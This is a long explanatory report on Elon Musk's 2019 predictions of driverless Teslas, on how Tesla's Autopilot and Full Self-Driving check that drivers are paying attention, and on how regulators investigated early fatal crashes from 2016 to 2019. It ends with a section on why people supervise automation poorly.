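# Elon Musk's 2019 prediction of fully self-driving Teslas and the crash record of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

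## Driver assistance, driverless cars and who investigates their crashes

In 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors that Teslas would soon drive themselves without supervision and that more than a million would work as robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 2020. That did not happen. By December 2026 Tesla was running a small driverless taxi service in parts of Texas and Florida, and owners still had to supervise their own cars. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Tesla's fine print still required a 93-year-old in one of its advertisements to watch the road.

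In the meantime, Teslas crashed, some fatally, while their drivers were using software that could steer and brake but still needed a driver's attention. Whether the driver or the company is at fault depends partly on what the software does and what the company asks of the driver.

### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators classify these systems using a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale dates from 2014 and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from PAVE, a group that teaches the public about the technology. The levels are easiest to understand by asking who has to watch the road, and then who is responsible for a crash.

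The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, adopted SAE's definitions of the levels of driving automation in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Up to Level 2, the driver has to watch the road. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, and the driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some circumstances, but the person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, so long as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of one city. Level 5 has no such limits. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

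The automation levels describe roles in the car but do not settle legal liability. At Level 2, a carmaker can blame the driver, whose job was to watch and step in. Tesla takes that position in its owner's manual, where *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states, "You are driving Model S at all times." The company may still be held responsible for the design. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) states that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. In a Level 4 car, the people inside are passengers, so questions about blame go to the company that built or runs the car.

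### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Robotaxi

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance package, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) uses the name only for the two features working together. By that definition, a crash with only cruise control on is not an Autopilot crash. Tesla intends Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear markings.

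Autopilot came with every new Tesla for nearly seven years. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla removed Autosteer from new cars in January 2026 and kept only the cruise control. Buyers in the United States and Canada who want the car to steer now have to subscribe to the more expensive package, at $99 a month. But NHTSA had counted about two million Teslas with Autopilot built by December 2023, so the name will appear in crash reports for years.

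Tesla's more expensive package is Full Self-Driving (FSD), which it has labelled "Supervised" since 2024. The driver can enter a destination and let the car pull out of its parking space, make turns, stop at traffic lights and park on arrival, on city streets as well as highways. Drivers can also choose how fast it drives, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max". Tesla warns in the manual that in rare cases the car may not slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light, and that drivers should never assume they know what it will do at an intersection. FSD does far more of the driving than Autopilot, but it is also a Level 2 system because the driver must supervise it just as closely.

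Robotaxi, with a capital R, is Tesla's own taxi service. Passengers order a car through an app, and in Texas and Florida it arrives with no human driver. The cars operate only inside a geofence, a mapped boundary, which fits the definition of Level 4. Most are Model Y cars. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that some in Austin and Dallas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service has the same name, but a driver supervises each car because of California's rules. Tesla began selling the Cybercab to the public in November 2026 and planned the first deliveries for December, as Klender (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*.

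### How a Tesla checks its driver

A Level 2 system relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, so carmakers add a driver engagement system, a set of sensors and warnings meant to keep the driver attentive.

For years Tesla relied mainly on torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, to monitor drivers' hands. A hand resting on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, and the software treats that small force as a sign that the driver is holding on. If it detects no force for a while, the car displays a message telling the driver to apply some.

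Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A sensor can detect a pull on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking or whether the driver has noticed a fire engine ahead. A light, even grip may not register at all, while a weight fixed to the wheel can register as a hand. Tesla forbids devices that defeat its checks and may permanently disable the feature in a car where it finds one. NHTSA's 2022 review included detailed data on eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. All eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars had given no attention warning until the last minute before the collision.

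If a driver pulls the wheel hard enough, the software switches Autosteer off but leaves cruise control on. Some drivers seem to have turned Autosteer off this way without realising it, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), and their cars drifted out of the lane with nobody steering properly.

In 2021, Tesla began using the cabin camera above the rear-view mirror to detect inattention on Autopilot, according to company release notes in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. Notebookcheck reported that a 2024 update made the camera the main check, with steering-wheel torque as the fallback when sunglasses, a low hat brim or poor visibility interfered. According to the current manual, the camera works through sunglasses, and the prompt to nudge the wheel appears when the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms. Tesla has also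 relaxed its instructions to drivers. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* told them to keep their hands on the wheel, but the current one tells them to stay attentive and ready to take over.

Tesla released another update in June 2026 to track the driver's gaze more precisely, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). A camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone, which a torque sensor cannot. But it measures only where the eyes point, so it may not detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

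If a driver ignores the prompts, the warnings escalate until the system shuts off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Tesla suspends a driver from Autosteer and FSD for one week after five strikeouts, but forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another. InsideEVs reported that in a late-2022 update, Tesla set the suspension at two weeks for drivers testing FSD.

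Elon Musk has made Tesla's message to drivers less clear by talking of owners texting while FSD drove. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Tesla's manual forbids handheld devices and that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state.

### Who investigates

NHTSA has the broadest powers. It can demand data from carmakers, investigate possible safety defects and seek recalls. Its authority covers software too, because federal law treats driver-assistance and driverless systems as motor vehicle equipment.

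The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates individual accidents. It determines their causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. It closes some cases without taking action, including one described by InsideEVs in which a 75-year-old man using Autopilot pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system. His Model 3 struck a minivan and then a pickup truck at about 110 mph, killing him and his wife. The car had alerted him several times because it detected no hands on the wheel.

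California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses manufacturers and dealers, and issues permits for testing and running driverless cars. It can also use the licences to police advertising. In December 2025 it objected to how Tesla marketed Autopilot and gave the company 60 days to fix the problem, according to Asianet Newsable's *What Autonomy Features Come Standard On New Tesla Vehicle Purchases*. The DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, Ro (2026) called this the likely reason that Tesla dropped Autopilot the next month. Electrek suggested a financial motive, since buyers who lose a free feature are more likely to subscribe.

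### A defect from first complaint to recall

Suppose one maker's Level 2 system sometimes fails to brake for a truck stopped across the lane at night. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation receives complaints and crash reports, sees a pattern and opens a preliminary evaluation. It asks the company for its crash data and engineering records, and may also ask competitors for data to compare.

If the pattern holds up, investigators upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, the deeper study that must come before NHTSA can seek a recall. They then review video and vehicle logs from each crash, test the cars and bring in specialists in human behaviour. The company may reply that its drivers ignored the manual, but that would not end the case if the investigators thought the misuse was foreseeable.

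The company may respond to the findings by filing a defect report and recalling the cars itself, often with a software update. NHTSA then closes the analysis. To check whether the remedy works, it can open a recall query and look at what happens to the repaired cars.

The Autopilot investigation went through all of these stages. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla filed its recall in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the analysis and opened a recall query.

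### The crash-reporting order

Before 2021, NHTSA learned of such crashes from news reports, owners' complaints and voluntary reports from companies. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

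A crash qualifies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or if someone tried and failed to switch it on in that time. The window matters because the system can give up control just before a crash. In sixteen crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles that NHTSA reviewed in 2022, Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. A rule that covered only crashes with the system on at impact could have missed them.

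Driverless systems face stricter rules than Level 2 systems. A vehicle built to drive itself counts as driverless under the order even with a safety operator aboard. NHTSA loosened the requirements for both groups in June 2025:

| | Before the change | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes that companies must report | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist | The same, without tow-aways, and only if a vehicle strikes the vulnerable road user |
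| Driverless crashes that companies must report | All | The Level 2 list plus tow-aways; also lesser crashes with likely damage above $1,000, or in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Deadline after learning of a death, a hospital case or a crash with a vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Months with nothing to report | Companies still filed a report | No report |

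NHTSA wrote in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that it made the change because the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often came several days later. The change also makes trends harder to read. Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but there were no injuries or air bag deployments appear in the older data but not in the newer, so a fall in reports after June 2025 need not mean fewer crashes.

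The reports also lack the data needed to calculate crash rates. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to tell the agency how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. If one maker's cars crashed 100 times in a billion miles and another's crashed 20 times in 50 million, the first maker would report five times as many crashes, even though the second maker's cars crashed four times as often per mile.

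The counts include allegations that companies must report but have not verified. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. Tesla probably learns of more of its crashes than most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned, because its cars transmit crash data automatically, while those makers relied mainly on customers' claims. But Tesla still misses some crashes. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mostly received data from crashes in which an air bag or a similar safety device fired, and air bags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021.

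## What Musk predicted in 2019

### Earlier deadlines

Musk had been forecasting driverless Teslas for years before 2019, when he gave investors a date. Dennin (2019), in *Tesla Autonomy Day*, traced his forecasts back to 2013, when he told the Financial Times that Tesla should be able to automate 90 percent of miles driven within three years. In June 2015 he expected full self-driving within three years, and in both December 2015 and April 2017 he expected it in about two.

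In October 2016 Musk also said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In February 2018 he said the trip could probably happen in three months, or six at most. Tesla missed those dates too. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), a legal blog's summary of a court ruling, neither side disputed that Tesla had yet to provide cross-country capability.

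Also in October 2016, Musk said that every new Tesla had the hardware for full, Level 5 automation. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Migliaccio & Rathod filed for a Tesla owner, records that buyers could pay $5,000 for the Enhanced Autopilot package and another $3,000 for the promised self-driving. But Niedermeyer's *Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered* (2019) points out that Tesla later admitted the processors in those cars were not powerful enough. In 2019 Musk made the same claim about cars with a new computer, and in April 2026 he conceded that that computer could not handle unsupervised driving either.

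### The podcast and Autonomy Day

On 19 February 2019 the investment firm ARK Invest released *On the Road to Full Autonomy With Elon Musk* (2019), a half-hour podcast interview. ARK was a friendly host; about 8 percent of its portfolio was in Tesla, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk* (2019). Musk said that by the end of the year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a parking lot and drive to a destination without intervention. *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) quoted him as adding, "That is not a question mark." He was less sure when a person could safely sleep in the car, and guessed towards the end of 2020.

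Musk called the first of these milestones "feature complete". He told ARK that the software would not be perfect at that point and would still need human oversight, as InsideEVs reported in *Musk* (2019). Regulators would also have to approve any driving without supervision.

Two months later, on 22 April, Tesla held an "Autonomy Day" for investors and streamed it online. Musk had promised on Twitter to free investors "from the tyranny of having to drive their own car", according to Verdict (2019). Tesla's opening speaker said the gap between investors' view of the company and what he saw inside it was widest on self-driving (Tesla, 2019). The company also had reason to want good news, because two days later it reported a quarterly loss of $702 million in its first-quarter update (2019).

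At the event, Musk gave dates for three steps, in remarks quoted by New Atlas. He said the software would be feature complete in 2019. Around the second quarter of 2020, Tesla would be confident that the person in the car did not need to pay attention. Towards the end of 2020, regulators in at least some places would agree.

He then predicted that Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road" in 2020, as Dennin quoted him. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), a live blog from an outlet sympathetic to Tesla, Musk said, "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update." Most of the robotaxis would belong to customers, who could add their cars to a ride-hailing network called the Tesla Network and withdraw them at will. Tesla would supply its own cars where there were too few customer-owned ones.

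### The claims one by one

Musk's statements contain seven claims that can be checked against what happened:

| Claim | Deadline | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving is feature complete | End of 2019 | How often a driver would still have to step in |
| Nobody in the car needs to pay attention | About the second quarter of 2020 | Tesla would be the judge, before regulators agreed |
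| Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Whether they would be carrying passengers or only able to |
| Level 5, with no geofence | Same dates as the first two claims | Whether bad weather would count |
| A software update makes existing cars driverless | 2020 | Which older cars would first need the new computer |
| Owners earn up to $30,000 a year | Once the network opens, in 2020 | Whether that is before or after Tesla's cut |
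| Tesla makes a car with no steering wheel or pedals | "Probably" 2021 | Whether customers could buy it |

On an earnings call in October 2019, Musk said "feature complete" meant that a car could get from home to work "most likely without interventions", while a driver still supervised. Mind Matters (2019) treated this as a retreat. Musk had already mentioned the need for supervision in February, but "most likely" was weaker than the certainty he had expressed then.

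Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis is harder to interpret. He also said that Tesla would have over a million cars with the new computer within a year, so he could generously be read as meaning cars that were able to work as taxis and were waiting for permission. His timetable supports that reading, because a million cars could hardly be carrying passengers in 2020 if the first regulators approved them only towards the end of that year. But even on that reading, a million cars would have to be able to drive safely with nobody watching. Jalopnik's *All the Big Claims Elon Musk Made About Tesla's Autonomous Driving Plans* (2019) quoted him promising that by the middle of 2020 Tesla would have over a million cars reliable enough "that no one needs to pay attention".

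Musk hedged less about where the cars would be able to drive themselves. He told investors that a system that needs a geofence is not real self-driving, and both Jalopnik and Verdict reported his goal as Level 5. A poster in *Q3 Earnings Call*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, recalled that Tesla had answered yes when asked whether "feature complete" meant Level 5 with no geofence. This is only one person's memory, but it is consistent with what Musk told investors.

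The $30,000 was Tesla's estimate of a robotaxi's yearly gross profit. Reisinger (2019) reported in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* that the owner and Tesla would share this amount. Tesla would take 30 percent, leaving the owner about $21,000. On an earnings call two days later, Musk gave a range that started at $10,000 (*TSLA Q1 2019 Earnings Call*, 2019). The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quoted him as saying of a slide showing possible revenues, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

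Tesla's estimate assumed a profit of 65 cents a mile. A car would need to drive about 46,000 profitable miles a year, or roughly 900 a week, to make $30,000. Musk expected a robotaxi to work up to 60 hours a week, so it would have to average 15 mph and never drive empty between fares, which is optimistic for a busy city. Jalopnik raised the bigger problem that if a million cars became taxis overnight, there would be far more rides than people wanted, and owners would earn much less.

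CleanTechnica and Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* (2019) both quoted Musk as saying that Tesla would probably make a car without a steering wheel or pedals in two years. Reisinger took him to mean that Tesla would stop making cars with them, which goes further than the quotation.

Musk qualified his prediction by saying that Tesla would not have regulators' approval everywhere in 2020, though he was very confident of getting it somewhere. He also accepted that it was fair to criticize him for being "not always on time", but said that he got things done in the end. He still told customers that it was "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla, and that within three years owning another car would be like owning a horse. The self-driving option cost $5,000 at the time, according to Digital Trends, and buyers would receive the feature when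 it was ready.

### Tesla's technical case

Tesla's engineers spent much of the event explaining why they expected to succeed, citing a new computer, their choice of sensors and the number of Teslas already on the road.

Tesla had designed the computer to replace one from the chipmaker Nvidia. Each board had two chips, so the car could keep driving if one failed. By Tesla's figures, the board performed 144 trillion operations a second on less than 100 watts and cost about 20 percent less than the Nvidia hardware. Musk called the chip the best in the world. Niedermeyer noted that Nvidia had a board that could perform 320 trillion operations a second, but it used 500 watts, so Tesla's performed more than twice as many operations per watt. Efficiency matters because the computer runs off the same battery as the motors. Musk said a computer drawing a kilowatt could cut a Model 3's range by a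 quarter in slow city traffic, where he expected most robotaxis to work.

Most of Tesla's competitors used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Musk called it "a fool's errand". He and his engineers argued that people drive using their eyes, so a computer that sees well enough should be able to drive using cameras. It can work out distances by comparing views from several cameras, or by tracking how objects shift as the car moves. Once it can do that reliably, they argued, lidar adds little besides cost. Musk said he had no prejudice against lidar, since he had led the development of one at SpaceX, his rocket company, for docking with the space station. Tesla also kept a forward-facing radar, which can detect things that cameras cannot see.

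Tesla's biggest advantage was the data it could collect from its customers' cars. Musk expected 500,000 Teslas with the full set of cameras to be on the road by the end of June 2019, which he said was 100 times as many as all other companies had combined. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, described how the company used these cars to train its neural networks, software that learns from examples. To predict when a car would cut in from the next lane, Tesla trained a network on clips of cars doing so. It then ran the network in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, where it made predictions without controlling anything. Engineers compared the predictions with what happened, improved the network and eventually let it influence the driving.

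Musk argued that simulation could not replace real-world driving, because engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of, and real roads produce millions of strange ones.

The strongest form of Musk's argument is about cost and scale. A company that relies on lidar and detailed maps has to equip expensive cars and prepare each city before operating there. Tesla's customers were paying for the cars and collecting the data. If cameras and a good enough neural network could drive on any road, Tesla could expand almost everywhere at once, and no competitor could quickly match it.

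Niedermeyer disputed several steps in the argument. Nvidia and Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in driverless cars, took events from real roads and replayed them in simulation with thousands of variations, rather than relying on invented situations. Tesla's customers would produce a great deal of data, but unlike professional test drivers they would not label what had gone wrong, so engineers would have to search for the useful moments. He also thought a second kind of sensor becomes more valuable in difficult situations, because it can confirm or contradict what the cameras detect.

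Some in the industry went further. Ford's chief technology officer considered lidar absolutely necessary for self-driving, according to Jalopnik.

### From a good demonstration to a safe driver

Niedermeyer's most important objection was that getting a car to drive itself is easier than proving that it is safe.

Suppose a car needs its driver's help once every 1,000 miles. Americans drive a typical car about 1,000 miles a month, so the owner would step in about once a month and might come to trust the car completely. An investor on a 20-mile test ride would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no mistake.

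In 2019, Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles and US police reported about 6.8 million crashes, or one crash for every stretch of just under 500,000 miles. The car in the example needs help roughly 500 times as often as human drivers have a police-reported crash.

A driver may take over when no crash is imminent, for example because the car is hesitating at a junction or has picked the wrong lane. If one in ten of these takeovers would otherwise have ended in a crash, the car on its own would crash every 10,000 miles, about 50 times as often as people do. To match human drivers, the figure would have to be one in 500. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the police never hear about many minor crashes, but it would still be very large. Musk had made a similar point in 2017, when he said that people would not be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand.

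If a million robotaxis each drove 900 miles a week, as Tesla's income estimate implied, they would need help about 900,000 times a week, and no driver would be there to give it.

Tesla's large fleet could help with part of this problem. To be 95 percent confident that a system crashes less than once in 500,000 miles, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash. US roads have about one death per 90 million miles, so the same test for deaths takes about 270 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need 54 years to cover that distance, while half a million Teslas could cover it in just over two weeks.

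But those Teslas would have drivers in them, so a good record would show that the software and the driver were safe together. Tesla would still have to work out what the car would have done alone. Engineers would also need to check that each software fix had not caused another problem. Musk's timetable allowed six months at most between a car with all its features and one that needed no attention from the driver. In the meantime, as Niedermeyer pointed out, safety would depend on customers staying alert while the car did almost everything.

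### What others expected

Tesla's shares fell 3.9 percent that day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* (2019) reported that the plan required "several leaps of faith". Reisinger noted that some experts thought self-driving cars could take up to a decade to become common. In a Twitter post that Packt reproduced, the public-education group PAVE responded that every car then on sale needed a driver to monitor it.

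Niedermeyer suspected that the forecast had more to do with Tesla's share price and car sales than with engineering. Tesla had already sold cars on the promise that they would one day drive themselves, so it could not easily switch to more expensive sensors or limit self-driving to a few cities. But he did not dismiss the project, because several well-respected people were working on it and Musk had surprised his doubters before.

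Other companies had also been too optimistic, but by 2019 many of them were moving their dates back. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said about two weeks before Autonomy Day that the industry had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system. General Motors had planned to launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch that July. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

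Waymo came closest to what it had promised, though on a much smaller scale. In 2018 it planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its fleet over two years, but in 2020 it had only several hundred vehicles. That October it opened a driverless taxi service to the public within a geofenced area in the Phoenix suburbs.

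## The early fatal crashes and the problem of driver attention, 2016 to 2020

Musk's timetable relied on Tesla owners to supervise their cars well until the cars no longer needed supervision. By the time he presented the timetable in April 2019, at least three people in the United States had died in Teslas running on Autopilot. The NTSB investigated all three crashes, and a fourth in which nobody was hurt. In all four, the driver did nothing to avoid a hazard that an attentive person would probably have noticed.

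### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and went underneath it. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed him.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructed the trip from the car's data. The weather was clear, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash.

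The car did not detect the truck either. Its emergency braking could recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, but Tesla had not designed it to handle traffic crossing from the side. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed their braking systems for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the steering-wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of that time. The car displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them. Touching the wheel reset the warning timer, and he once went nearly six minutes without a detectable touch. Investigators could not establish what he was doing instead. They found no sign that he was using his phone or a laptop, but damage to the devices left some doubt.

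He was also using Autopilot on a road for which Tesla had not intended it. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", and elsewhere specified roads that drivers enter and leave by ramps, where no truck can turn across the traffic. But the software classed the road as suitable and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out that the road was arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual anyway. He also objected to the name Autopilot, because ordinary drivers, unlike airline pilots, may take it to mean that they have no job to do while it is on.

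The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

NHTSA had reached a more favourable conclusion eight months earlier. It opened a preliminary evaluation covering 43,781 Teslas in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA had looked for cases in which the systems failed to perform as designed, whereas the NTSB criticised the design itself for taking too little account of how people behave.

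Tesla tightened its warnings in September 2016. At highway speeds, a driver with no hands on the wheel got a first warning after two minutes, or three if there was a car ahead. Previously, the first warning had come after one to five minutes. Three warnings in a trip switched Autosteer off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Under that rule, the Williston driver would have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck. But Tesla's intervals were still longer than those in a United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, which called for a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

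### Culver City and Mountain View, California, 2018

In January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck that was blocking a carpool lane on Interstate 405 in Culver City. When the vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes, Autopilot sped the car up to fill the gap, and it struck the truck at about 31 mph. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for most of the previous 14 minutes. Nobody was injured. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and again faulted a design that made it too easy to disengage from driving, according to Consumer Reports (2019).

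Two months later, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple, was driving a Model X on US-101 in Mountain View. An exit lane splits off to the left there, and the paved wedge between the two roads ends in a concrete barrier. About seven seconds before the crash, Autopilot began steering left, out of the lane and into the wedge. It also accelerated, and the car hit the barrier at about 71 mph.

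Huang's hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash, as the car travelled about 600 feet. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The car gave no alert as it approached the barrier. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, thought the car's radar must have picked up the barrier's reflective metal, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*. But road signs and bridges also reflect radar, so carmakers commonly programmed their systems to ignore much of what was not moving.

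Autopilot created the hazard at Mountain View by steering out of a clear lane, whereas at Williston it had failed to react to one. A supervising driver therefore has to watch the car's steering as well as the traffic, and be ready to correct the steering within seconds.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver. California's agencies shared responsibility for how badly he was hurt. The barrier had an attenuator in front of it, a metal cushion that crumples to absorb a crash, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the driver in that earlier crash survived with no major injuries.

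In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from this investigation for releasing information about the crash. Companies normally take part in the NTSB's investigations and agree not to publish evidence before it has been checked.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

Ten days after Musk said on ARK's podcast that he was certain about full self-driving, a Tesla crashed in Delray Beach in almost the same way as the one at Williston. Early on 1 March 2019, a truck rolled past a stop sign at the end of a farm's driveway and started across a highway at about 11 mph. A Model 3 on Autopilot struck the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone and went under it. Neither the car nor its 50-year-old driver had braked. The trailer tore off the roof and killed the driver, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet.

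The driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost all of the last eight seconds, according to Claims Journal (2019). Tesla said he had not used Autopilot at any other time on that drive. Ten seconds is hardly long enough to grow bored with supervising the car, so he more likely trusted Autopilot from the moment he turned it on.

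Restricting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic might have saved him, whereas a stricter timer on the steering wheel would not have, because even the European rule allowed 15 seconds. The road restriction would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because US-101 was the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for, but a sensor that detected Huang looking at his phone could have warned him. The NTSB had asked Tesla for both road restrictions and attention monitoring in 2017.

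The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again listed the probable cause as a truck driver's failure to yield and a car driver's overreliance on automation. This time the NTSB also blamed Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers set such limits.

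### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB's main requests in 2017 and 2020 had mixed results:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system from working in conditions it was not designed for (2017) | Tesla and five other carmakers | The other five replied. Tesla had sent no formal reply by October 2021 |
| Find a better way to sense whether the driver is attentive (2017) | The same six | As above, though Tesla began using its cabin camera for this in 2021 |
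| Develop a way to verify that carmakers limit where their systems work (2017) | NHTSA | NHTSA declined in June 2020 |
| Define and require crash data on automated systems (2017) | NHTSA and the Department of Transportation | The NTSB closed these requests in March 2026, rated the response unacceptable and issued a new one |
| Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects (2020) | NHTSA | NHTSA declined in June 2020, then opened an investigation in August 2021 |
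| Develop standards for driver monitoring, then require it (2020) | NHTSA | There was still no US standard in March 2026, when the NTSB replaced the request with a more specific one |

An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients answer within 90 days and that Tesla's silence was "not the norm". The agency returned to the subject at its February 2020 meeting on the Mountain View crash and issued nine new recommendations, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020). Some went to phone makers, including Apple, because of the game on Huang's phone.

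NHTSA explained its refusals in a letter to the NTSB (NHTSA, 2020). It argued that the conditions a system is designed for include weather, light, traffic, speed and type of road, that every maker's system is different, and that software updates keep changing these systems. The law requires NHTSA's standards to be objective and practicable, and the agency saw no way to write a single test that covered all this variation. It also pointed out that these systems, by definition, depend on an attentive driver.

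Those are real difficulties for a standard that covers every condition, but they apply less to a limit based on road type, the condition that mattered most at Williston and Delray Beach. Tesla's software already used satellite positioning and map data to classify roads and set the maximum speed accordingly. It could have used the same data to decide whether Autosteer should be available.

The letter also stated that NHTSA had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted". Fourteen months later, the agency opened the investigation that led to the 2023 recall. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained in a letter to Tesla that the company was letting owners try out FSD on public roads without first fixing the flaws that had allowed the three fatal crashes, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. Tesla maintained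 that drivers should always pay attention, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

### Why people supervise automation badly

A driver who watched the road constantly would have avoided most of these crashes, but people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. A driver on Autopilot has a similar task and may also be tempted to look at a phone.

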